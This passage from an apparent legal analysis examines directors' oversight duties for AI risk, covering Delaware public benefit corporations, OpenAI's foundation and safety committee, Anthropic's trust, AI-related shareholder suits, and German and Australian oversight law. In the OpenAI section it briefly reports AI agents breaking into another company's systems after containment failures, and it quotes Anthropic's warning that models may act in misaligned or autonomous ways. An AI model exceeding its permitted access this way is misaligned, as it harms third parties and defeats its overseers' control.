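OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors owe the ordinary oversight duty. Both are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Delaware statute mostly gives these directors more freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation such as Boeing have, and it gives the people they might endanger no right to sue. Both companies have added controls of their own. OpenAI made promises to two state attorneys general, and Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its board.

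### The duty to balance

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit, but it sets no weights for them. At least every two years, the company must also give shareholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, and the results, but nobody outside the company has to check this statement.

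The directors have strong legal protection. They owe no duty to the people whose interests they must balance. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a city's water pumps, the residents could not sue the developer's directors for giving their interests too little weight, though they might sue the company for their injuries. The directors also meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision about the balance is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it, which is true of few decisions.

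Even directors who fail this test will probably owe no damages. Unless they have a conflict of interest, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, so the usual charter clause covers it. A company that wanted shareholders to be able to enforce its mission could provide otherwise in its charter.

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, about 20,600 shares would qualify, which many pension funds could afford. OpenAI had no listed shares when it restructured in October 2025. San Jose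 Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* valued about 26% of the company at $130 billion, so 2% was worth roughly $10 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it would not go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

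### Balancing suits and oversight suits

The ownership threshold applies only to suits to enforce the balance. Section 361 keeps general corporate law in force for these companies except where the special rules differ, and none of those rules concerns monitoring. A shareholder with a single share can therefore bring an oversight claim if she can show demand futility and bad faith.

Suppose that Pellworth, the hypothetical AI developer, is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop AI responsibly. Its directors read the head of safety's memo about the failed safeguards and discuss the danger to the public for two hours. They vote to release the model on time because they think a delay would let a less careful competitor take the market. A shareholder who thinks they gave the public too little weight would have to meet the threshold to sue, and would almost certainly lose because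 the directors were informed and disinterested.

Suppose that Pellworth's directors had never arranged to hear about safety tests, though they knew they should have. Section 365 would not protect them, because they would have made no decision. A shareholder with one share could bring an oversight claim for the $300 million that Pellworth paid after the attack.

The directors would probably argue that this is really a balancing suit, since a board that ignores safety also neglects the people at risk. If the judge agreed, a small shareholder in an unlisted company could not sue at all, and the charter clause would normally rule out damages. The shareholder could answer that she is suing because the directors knowingly avoided learning about a central risk, not because of how they balanced competing interests. Such conduct would be bad faith in any Delaware company. That answer seems right,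 but CNA notes that very few cases interpret the law on public benefit corporations.

### Does a public purpose make safety mission critical?

Anthropic's charter purpose is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", as CNA quotes it. The 2021 version referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to Willison (2026). OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

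A plaintiff could use these words as Strine used the importance of food safety in *Marchand*, to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Directors of a company that exists to develop AI responsibly would struggle to argue that they thought safety was a minor issue. This would be especially hard for Anthropic's directors because the company's stock-market filing included about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company told investors that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Federal law requires a majority of the directors to sign such a filing, so the warning is good evidence that they knew which risks to monitor, although the door-plug ruling shows that a general warning of this kind is not a red flag.

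The directors' best reply is that a charter purpose is not positive law. SolarWinds' shareholders lost partly because no statute required the company to protect its systems, and a company's promise to be responsible does not make carelessness illegal. But Delaware's statute requires the board of a public benefit corporation to set objectives and adopt standards for measuring progress. If the company's purpose is responsible development, a board with no information about safety would struggle to do this honestly. This argument has limits, because directors choose the standards. They could measure the benefit to humanity by counting diseases their models helped to treat, and say little about safety tests.

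The public purpose is much less useful to a plaintiff once the directors have considered a risk and made a decision. The business judgment rule lets an ordinary board delay a product for safety, and the board of a public benefit corporation can also defend a delay that costs shareholders money over the long term. It can also defend an early release by pointing to the people the model will help. CNA reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that directors selling such a company do not have an ordinary board's duty to get the highest reasonable price.

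A stated safety purpose therefore supports a claim against directors who set up no safety reporting, but it also helps directors justify what they do with the reports they receive.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which later ran a for-profit business. Its first plan for restructuring would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose offices supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published her conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, signed a six-page agreement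 with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main terms are:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from special shares that the foundation's board may choose to give up.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or to issue most other kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors.
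- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
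- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

The rule about what directors may consider goes further than Section 365, which requires the board of every public benefit corporation to weigh shareholders' financial interests. The California agreement bases the rule on Section 141(a) of the corporation statute, which allows a charter to alter the board's usual powers. Because there is little case law, it is uncertain whether a charter can remove one of the interests that the statute requires directors to balance.

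Whether a decision breaks the rule also depends on the director's motive. An OpenAI director could not vote to release a model early to protect revenue, but she could vote for the same release because she thought humanity would be better off if OpenAI stayed ahead of less careful developers. The rule would matter most if records showed that the directors had decided for financial reasons, because a plaintiff could then accuse them of knowingly violating the charter. Directors seldom put such a motive in the minutes, and Delaware's 2025 statute makes their emails hard to obtain.

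The safety committee would also make it hard to claim that the directors had no oversight system, since SolarWinds' directors won with far less powerful committees. A plaintiff could respond that the committee belongs to the foundation, whereas Strine wanted information to reach the company's own board. The agreement gives Kolter what the company's directors receive but does not require his committee to report to them.

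The two boards overlap enough to fill most of that gap. In September 2026 Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. But the overlap weakens the foundation's control, because directors who wanted to discipline the company's board would be disciplining a board they sit on. OpenAI had promised a second foundation-only director within a year. With about a month left, it had not named one, and two directors who joined that July sat on both boards.

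Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It was also unclear whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain AI agents before some agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and a red-flag claim would depend heavily on whether it had.

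### What the attorneys general can enforce

An attorney general can take OpenAI to court without owning shares. Under the California agreement, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and his office can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved his rights if it was not.

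Jennings's authority comes from Delaware's law on nonprofits, which makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. She wrote that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The nonprofit law therefore gives the public a representative, which the statute on public benefit corporations does not. The foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and to the public, so the attorney general could act if they neglected their oversight of the company. Unlike a shareholder, she would not have to show that the company had lost money.

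But nobody can make an attorney general sue. Both attorneys general have many other responsibilities, and California has an economic interest in OpenAI's success. According to the agreement, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of economic benefit each year, and OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters there. The agreement sets no fines. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. A year later, the campaigners reported that nothing about the meetings with the attorneys general was public.

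Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company and Altman, and the case went to trial in federal court in California in May 2026. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is odd because the foundation's committee can halt releases, and it might interest an attorney general who wanted to know how seriously the directors take that power.

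Shareholders might also use the California agreement in an oversight suit, as Facebook's shareholders used that company's privacy consent order. OpenAI's agreement is weaker evidence because it is a contract rather than a regulator's order. Still, its directors know they promised a state government to put the mission first on safety. If they consciously ignored that promise, they could not easily argue that they had merely misjudged a business risk.

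### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety while allowing profits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They combined a public benefit corporation with a trust run by people who have no financial stake in the company. The trust has five trustees and holds a single Class T share. It uses that share to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

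The founders also have a special share, held by a company made up of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If the founders cannot agree, their share votes in proportion to everyone else's. It begins to expire if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and disappears after a further 450. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a lawyer compares Anthropic's draft filings, reports that the first draft had no founder share.

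It is unclear how far the trust can restrain the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members at the time of the October 2026 filing were the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official. Boeing had no comparable committee before the 737 MAX crashes. Having such a committee would not prove that Anthropic's directors hear about serious failures, but it would make bad faith harder to infer.

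In the filing, Anthropic described its directors' duties much as Section 365 does. It told investors that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering the three interests, and that the board might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour. An early version, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, mentioned decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who bought shares after reading this would have little ground to complain if the board later held back a profitable model. They would have more if the board failed to monitor the company's models, because the protection depends on directors being informed.

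The trust could make even that complaint harder to bring. A shareholder who wants to sue without first asking Anthropic's board must show that at least four of its seven directors could not decide impartially. Even if ties to the founders disqualified all three directors the trust did not elect, she would still have to disqualify one it did elect. If the trust had chosen well, that director would be independent of the founders, so she would have to show that the director faced a substantial likelihood of liability for bad faith. Independent directors are good for oversight, but their independence also lets the board keep control of the company's legal claims.

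### Who would have a reason to sue?

| Who | Power over the directors | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Any shareholder | Oversight claim | Must show bad faith and demand futility |
| Holders of 2%, or $2 million of listed shares if less | Suit to enforce the balance | Law protects informed, disinterested decisions |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove directors, halt releases, sue as a shareholder | Its board largely overlaps with the company's |
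| Attorneys general | Enforce OpenAI's promises and the foundation's duties | Free not to act |
| Anthropic's trust | Elect and remove most directors | Cannot meet the threshold for a balancing suit on its own |
| The public | None under the benefit corporation statute | Directors owe it no duty |

Critics can fairly say that the people with the strongest interest in safety have the weakest legal claims. Shareholders can sue, but their interest is in the value of their shares. They may want damages after a disaster costs the company money, but prefer a faster release before one happens. Some could use a balancing suit to argue that the board gave safety too much weight. OpenAI's foundation owns enough shares to bring a balancing suit, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company board they would be suing. Anthropic's trust has only one share, which carries no financial rights.

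Supporters of these structures can reply that a lawsuit is a poor way to supervise a company that might cause irreversible harm. A court normally considers an oversight claim only after the loss, and makes the shareholder prove what directors knew. The foundation's committee can stop a release without proving anything, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it has delayed some releases. The trust can replace directors simply because it thinks they are giving safety too little attention, whereas Boeing's shareholders had no such body acting for them in 2018.

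This reply is persuasive if the people holding these powers are well informed and willing to use them. If they are not, the law offers little further protection. The attorneys general can act against OpenAI's foundation if it is negligent, but they have no comparable agreement with Anthropic, whose trust has no charity above it. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders. Their main legal remedy is an oversight claim that the directors acted in bad faith, which shareholders of any other Delaware company can also bring.

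## Alphabet, Apple and CVS: the first shareholder suits over AI

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026). Shareholders were already bringing AI suits in federal courts, mainly about the material companies had used to train their models and what companies had told investors. The most important of these suits concern Apple, Alphabet and CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna. None of them followed a disaster like those at Blue Bell and Boeing.

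### Pirated books and recorded voices

In April 2026 a union pension plan sued Adobe's executives. AI Law Wiki's *News Adobe Shareholder Derivative Suit 2026* (2026) describes it as the first derivative suit over training AI on copyrighted works. Other shareholders sued over Microsoft and NVIDIA. The August suit against Apple's leaders was the fifth of its kind, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026). ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* reports that law professor Ann Lipton thought the early suits might be "feelers" to see how courts respond.

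Phil Rosen, an Apple shareholder, sued fourteen current and former directors and officers, accusing them in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) of adopting an "unlawful business strategy". He alleges that Apple trained language models on Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books, and a video model on clips from about 3.1 million YouTube videos. He also says Apple extracted voiceprints from recordings without the written consent that Illinois law requires.

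In November Rosen and the same law firm sued thirteen of Alphabet's leaders, including its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes similar allegations about books, images, music and voices. Alphabet had not responded by the end of November.

### What the directors would have to have known

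Rosen mainly makes a law-breaking claim, like the one in Massey, but he also makes red-flag claims. In his Apple complaint, he calls the lawsuits against other AI developers "blazing red flags", and Eslinger (2026) reports that he accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags too.

The law is still unclear on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. A director who honestly believed the company's lawyers that it was legal did not knowingly break the law. Pirated copies are harder to defend, but Rosen would have to show that Apple's directors knew about them. He points out that Books3 became unavailable in October 2023 because of reported copyright infringement, six months before Apple released models allegedly trained on it. The notice saying so was in a dataset's documentation, where an engineer might have seen it but a director almost certainly would not.

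Two shareholder proposals are better evidence of what the directors knew. In 2024 a group of union-linked funds asked Apple for a report on its use of AI, and objected to training on copyrighted works without consent. A 2025 proposal raised the same concern. Apple's board opposed both, so the directors can hardly say they had not heard of the issue. But in 2025 they told shareholders that Apple conducted a "legal review for each component in the training corpus". If they believed this, they had good reason to think the training was lawful. Rosen's case would be much stronger if he could show that they knew the review had found pirated books.

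It would be difficult to claim that Apple's board had no oversight system, because the complaint describes an audit committee that reviews legal compliance and a board that receives regular updates on AI. Rosen cites public filings, press releases, Apple's online documents and media reports, but no evidence like the board minutes that helped the shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing.

Parts of the complaint also look hastily adapted. It says Apple's board has eleven directors but names eight, and its web link to Apple's proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote, contains Adobe's stock symbol. Both of Rosen's complaints say Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle with music publishers (Apple complaint; Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*, 2026), but Anthropic agreed to pay that sum to authors (Publishers Weekly, *Apple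 Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement*, 2025). These errors do not defeat the claims, but a shareholder who wants to sue without first asking the board to do so needs specific facts about each director, and text reused from one company to the next seldom contains them.

### Which state's law applies

Apple is a California corporation, so its directors do not owe Delaware's oversight duty, but California law may be stricter. Under the statute that Rosen quotes, a charter cannot shield directors from liability for "an unexcused pattern of inattention that amounts to an abdication" of their duty, or for reckless disregard when they should have known of a risk of serious injury to the company. A California plaintiff might therefore not need the inference about directors' knowledge that Strine drew in *Marchand*.

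Alphabet is a Delaware company, so its case could produce an early ruling on how the state's oversight duty applies to AI, though a federal judge's ruling would not bind Delaware courts. Rosen named ten directors, and if they make up the whole board, he must show that at least five could not decide impartially whether to sue. Page and Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint. As at Facebook, close ties to powerful founders might disqualify other directors.

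### Did Alphabet overpay for its own shares?

Much of the harm Rosen alleges is liability that the companies may face in future, so he also alleges a more immediate loss. Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back its shares between April 2023 and November 2025, and he argues that it overpaid because investors did not know about the legal risk in its AI models. If he is right, the company lost only the excess, which would be about $1.7 billion if the price was 1% too high.

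The theory conflicts with Rosen's use of lawsuits as red flags. He says a copyright suit against Google in July 2023 put the directors on notice, but investors could read about that suit too. He could answer that only the directors knew its allegations were true, but then he would have to prove they knew.

### CVS and half-truths about profits

The CVS suit is a securities class action, in which investors sue for their own losses. Pension funds represent investors who bought CVS shares between November 2022 and October 2024, according to BLB&G's *Louisiana Sheriffs Pension and Relief Fund v. CVS Health Corporation, et al*. The funds allege that CVS improperly denied medical claims using AI and prior authorisation, which requires patients to get the insurer's approval before treatment. CVS then credited its results to its "strong underlying performance".

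On 27 August 2026 Judge Margaret Garnett let part of the investors' suit against CVS proceed. BFA (2026), one of the investors' law firms, quotes her as writing that prior authorisation and AI had produced "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings" while CVS named other causes for its success. Varona (2026) reports that the surviving claims concern "actionable half-truths", statements that mislead because of what they leave out. *CVS Can't Get Second Shot At Tossing Investors' AI Use Suit* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October the judge refused CVS another attempt at dismissal. CVS says that trends after the pandemic affected its results as they affected other insurers', according to *Insurer Says COVID Fallout, Not AI Scheme, Behind Securities' Class Allegations* (Mealey's, 2025). Neither side's account has been tested at trial.

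Garnett could rule without deciding whether the denials were illegal or whether the board had monitored them. The investors could base their case on CVS's published statements, and they did not have to show that the board was too compromised to sue. In the door-plug case, Zurn likewise distinguished between misleading investors and failing at oversight. Investors in securities suits must prove their losses, among other things, but they do not have to prove bad faith.

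Rosen's claim that Apple's proxy statements misled shareholders requires even less. He says it rests "solely on negligence".

| Claim | State of mind the plaintiff alleges or must prove | Who would receive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: breach of directors' duties | Bad faith, if the claim concerns oversight | Alphabet |
| Apple: breach of directors' duties | Knowledge or recklessness | Apple |
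| Apple: misleading proxy statements | Negligence | Apple |
| CVS: misleading investors | Knowledge or recklessness | Investors who bought shares |

A company can avoid further half-truths by disclosing how much money its AI saves, while still denying insurance claims as before. In an oversight suit, a court would ask whether the directors had tried to find out if those denials were lawful.

### When a tool becomes mission critical

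Under the Caremark rulings, directors' duty of oversight depends on how central a risk is to the company, not on whether AI is involved. Adopting an AI tool does not by itself expose directors to damages, and no board needs regular reports on software that drafts marketing emails. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, takes a broader view in a guest post on The D&O Diary. He calls the decision to build or deploy AI "a Caremark event" and writes that directors' personal exposure begins before anyone switches the tool on. But he goes on to say that the board needs its own oversight structure when a tool affects a risk central to the company's business or compliance.

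Ostrey is a hypothetical health insurer. Its software recommends which treatments to refuse, and its staff approve nearly every recommendation. Customers buy insurance to have valid claims paid, so claims handling is as central to Ostrey as food safety was to Blue Bell. If the software in effect decides claims, the board needs a way to learn how well it works.

Which law applies depends on the type of insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) covers most employers' health plans, and the Medicare Act covers private Medicare plans. In 2025 a California judge let claims under ERISA and the state's unfair competition law proceed against Cigna, according to Law360's *Judge Allows Insureds' ERISA, UCL Claims Against Cigna* (2025). The court dismissed the case in August 2026, a day after the parties made a joint filing, according to Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna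 Corporation et al*.

Other patients have relied on their contracts. A Kentucky judge let some claims against Humana proceed because they depended largely on whether the contract allowed AI in claims review, as Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2025). In Minnesota, contract claims survived against an insurer that allegedly knew its model had a 90% error rate, according to Law360's *Insurer's Dismissal Motion Partially Denied In Suit Alleging It Illegally Employs AI* (2025). The difference between ERISA and contract claims would matter to Ostrey's directors, because a board that tolerates ERISA violations is letting the company break the law, but it could argue that the risk of breaching a contract is an ordinary business risk.

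Suppose Ostrey's directors learn that patients appeal 2% of the software's denials and win nine appeals out of ten. That is a good reason to have doctors check a sample of the other 98%. It does not mean that 90% of all denials are wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If the directors order the check and act on the results, they have made a good-faith effort. If they refuse because they suspect the software is breaking the law and want to keep the savings, they are in much the same position as the directors of Regions, the bank accused of delaying an end to illegal overdraft fees.

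A supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applicants is subject to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, and to another federal statute that protects older workers. New York City also requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Meson, the federal agency that enforces Title VII holds employers fully liable for discrimination by a tool they bought. He adds that a California court has let applicants proceed with claims against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The vendor may therefore be liable too.

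The legal duties are clear, but hiring is probably not a mission-critical risk for a supermarket, so a no-system claim against its directors would be weak. They could still face a red-flag claim if they read an audit showing that the software unlawfully rejected older applicants and they knowingly let it continue. Hiring would be a mission-critical risk for Workday or a recruitment agency, whose business depends on it.

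Meson also calls the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST, "mandatory in effect". Texas gives companies that follow the framework a defence under the state's AI law. But he acknowledges that there is not yet a body of court decisions citing it. SolarWinds' shareholders also relied on guidance in their suit, and they lost. Even if courts come to treat the framework as the standard of reasonable care, falling short of it would only be negligence.

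### Boards that rely on AI to monitor other risks

Banks use AI to look for money laundering, and some companies use it to filter employees' complaints. At Boeing in 2018, managers decided what the directors heard about safety. Filtering software can keep warnings from a board in the same way, even if nobody intends it to.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Matera argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. If a model misses misconduct, the directors have not ignored a warning, because they never received one. He writes that this changes if they learn the system is missing problems and still do nothing.

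Suppose a bank's software raises 4,000 alerts a month about suspicious payments, and an update cuts this to 900. Management tells the board that the new version produces fewer false alarms. That may be true, or the software may be missing more crimes. The bank could find out by running known laundering cases through the new version and having staff check a sample of the payments it cleared. Directors who do not think to ask for these tests are at worst careless. If the compliance chief tells them that the software missed half of the known cases, and the directors knowingly leave the software in place with no other check, a red-flag claim becomes plausible.

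AmSouth's directors won *Stone v. Ritter* after the shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the board, so Matera misdescribes the case when he cites it as one in which liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations. The Regions case, in which the audit committee had received a specific warning, supports his argument better.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and competent experts. Matera says this reliance must be informed and that directors must reassess it periodically. California's version, which Rosen quotes in the Apple complaint, covers reliance on officers, employees, professional advisers and board committees. It does not mention software, so directors there would have to rely on the person who vouches for the system. That person might be the vendor, who has an interest in saying it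 works. Asking for an independent test is sensible, but merely forgetting to reassess a system is not bad faith under Delaware law.

### Disclosure and insurance

Apple told shareholders in 2025 that its full board received regular updates on AI and that its audit committee helped oversee AI's effects on privacy. Such disclosures help directors defeat a claim that they had no oversight system, but if the oversight did not take place, investors can claim that the company misled them. Many organisations have little to disclose. Meson cites IBM research finding that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. The lack of a written policy does not establish bad faith, because a board can receive good reports about a central risk without one.

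Insurance may affect who sues. Rosen's Apple complaint describes a common exclusion in directors' policies for claims that the company brings against its directors and officers. A shareholder derivative suit over the same conduct may still be covered. If a board sued the chief executive for hiding an AI failure, the company could lose access to insurance money that shareholders might have recovered for it. Meson reports that insurers selling cyber policies have begun asking about AI when companies renew, and that weak answers can affect price and coverage.

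## Siemens, Star Entertainment and Shell: the duty in Germany, Australia and Britain

In Germany, Australia and Britain, directors can breach their oversight duties through carelessness alone, whereas Delaware requires bad faith. But shareholders in Germany and Britain find it harder to bring a case than Delaware shareholders do, and in Australia the most important plaintiff is a public regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so none of these rules govern their boards, but the British rules govern the directors of DeepMind, Alphabet's British subsidiary.

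### Siemens: a finance chief pays for a defective system

A German public company has a management board, made up of the executives who run the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees them. The best-known German ruling on compliance concerns Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, who headed corporate finance at the engineering group Siemens and sat on its management board from 1998 to 2006.

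Siemens employees kept slush funds to pay bribes abroad, and later disguised the bribes as fees under sham consultancy contracts. *Aktienrechtliche Compliance-Pflichten im Praxistest* (Fleischer, 2014) recounts the court's finding that the management board repeatedly heard about bribery cases and weaknesses in the compliance system, but did too little about either. Siemens paid German fines of €201 million and €395 million. In January 2008 the supervisory board demanded damages from members of the management board and offered to settle, and nine of them accepted. Neubürger denied any breach and refused a €4 million settlement.

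Siemens then sued Neubürger for €15 million, part of its loss. The claim covered €12.85 million for a US law firm's investigation of the slush funds and €2.15 million for a payment to someone in Nigeria under a consultancy contract that was probably invalid. In December 2013 the Munich Regional Court awarded the full €15 million. Prosecutors had earlier dropped a criminal investigation of Neubürger, partly for lack of suspicion and partly in return for a payment.

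The court began from the principle that members of a management board must obey the law themselves and organise their departments so that employees obey it too. This applied even in countries where bribes might be the only way to win business. Neubürger argued that nobody could have recognised a duty to run a compliance system at the time. Fleischer disagrees, pointing out that two journal articles, one of them his own, had discussed it in detail in 2003.

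Neubürger also could not argue that compliance was somebody else's job. It belongs to the whole management board, which may delegate tasks but must make sure that the system works. Siemens's board had never clearly assigned compliance to one of its members, and the divisional managers below it were not a substitute. If his colleagues rejected his proposals for improving the system, he had to go to the supervisory board, according to *BB-Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2013* (2014). In the McDonald's case, by contrast, Laster left it unclear when a Delaware officer must bypass the chief executive.

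### Early warning and the burden of proof

Section 91(2) of the German Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to set up a monitoring system that will detect early any developments that threaten the company's existence. The developments need not be illegal. A bank's exposure to bad mortgages or a software company's exposure to hackers could qualify. It is unsettled whether Delaware's duty covers such business risks. But section 91(2) only requires the board to detect the danger. Once the members know about it, section 93(1) protects a decision to accept the risk if they reasonably believed they were well informed and acting for the company's benefit.

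The Munich court did not decide whether the duty to have a compliance system comes from section 91(2) or from the general duty of care. Fleischer prefers the duty of care because bribery fines seldom threaten a company's existence, and at Siemens they did not. Section 91(2) may fit a small AI developer better, since one disaster could produce claims larger than its assets. But because the section protects only the company's survival, only the general duty of care would apply if a model injured thousands of people and its developer could easily afford the damages. The general duty also matters for a GmbH, the usual form for smaller German businesses, because the law on GmbHs has no equivalent of section 91(2).

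Under section 93(2), members of the management board who breach their duties must compensate the company. The company must first show its loss and some conduct that might have been a breach. If the members dispute that they were careless, they must then prove that they took proper care. The rule exists because executives know best what they did and why, but it can be hard on those who have left the company and no longer have their files. Missing records count against an executive in Germany without any further inference, whereas the shareholders suing Boeing's board in Delaware needed a judge to infer from missing records that nobody had discussed safety.

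The supervisory board brings the claim on the company's behalf. In *ARAG/Garmenbeck* (1997), Germany's highest civil court held that the supervisory board must normally pursue a claim that is likely to succeed, unless weighty interests of the company count against it. An impartial Delaware board has much more freedom to drop a claim. A weakness of the German system is that a lawsuit against the executives may reveal how poorly the supervisory board oversaw them. Shareholders can ask a court for permission to sue if they hold 1% of the share capital or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, but they need facts that suggest dishonesty or a gross breach of the law.

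No higher court reviewed the Siemens ruling. Neubürger appealed, but the case settled out of court, according to Mondaq's *Liability of managing directors for inadequate compliance organization*. Freshfields' *Compliance duties on German boards* (2023) suggests that the ruling is nonetheless the most cited German decision on boards' compliance duties, and that it has held up over time.

### Star Entertainment: what the board was not told

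Star Entertainment runs casinos in Sydney and Queensland. It did much of its business with junkets, firms that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often arrange their credit. Suncity was the largest, and its gamblers had an exclusive room called Salon 95. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, reports in *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) that Star's turnover from Suncity was about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year.

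In December 2022 ASIC sued eleven of Star's current and former directors and officers. It relied entirely on section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, a negligence standard that requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. ASIC did not accuse anyone of acting in bad faith and did not have to prove that Star had broken the law.

The Federal Court's rulings left the defendants in very different positions:

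| Defendant | Result | Fine | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Liable after trial | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | Liable after trial | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | Admitted breaches | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | Admitted breaches | A$60,000 | 9 months |
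| Seven non-executive directors | Cleared | None | None |

Bekier and Martin must also pay 45% of the regulator's costs, according to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Both appealed in July 2026. The regulator did not appeal against the ruling on the seven non-executives, who most closely resembled the outside directors of Boeing or Blue Bell.

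They won largely because the executives had withheld information from them. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) describes what the directors and the executives knew. In 2016 the directors received an independent report that found Star's controls on junkets adequate, and a government review the next year was also positive. In May 2018 the accounting firm KPMG found serious deficiencies in how Star vetted junkets, but the board saw only a summary that left them out. That month Bekier received an email about large quantities of cash changing hands in Salon 95. In 2019 Martin received a report from the Hong Kong Jockey Club saying that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises". She did not pass the report on, and she removed information about Suncity from a draft board paper.

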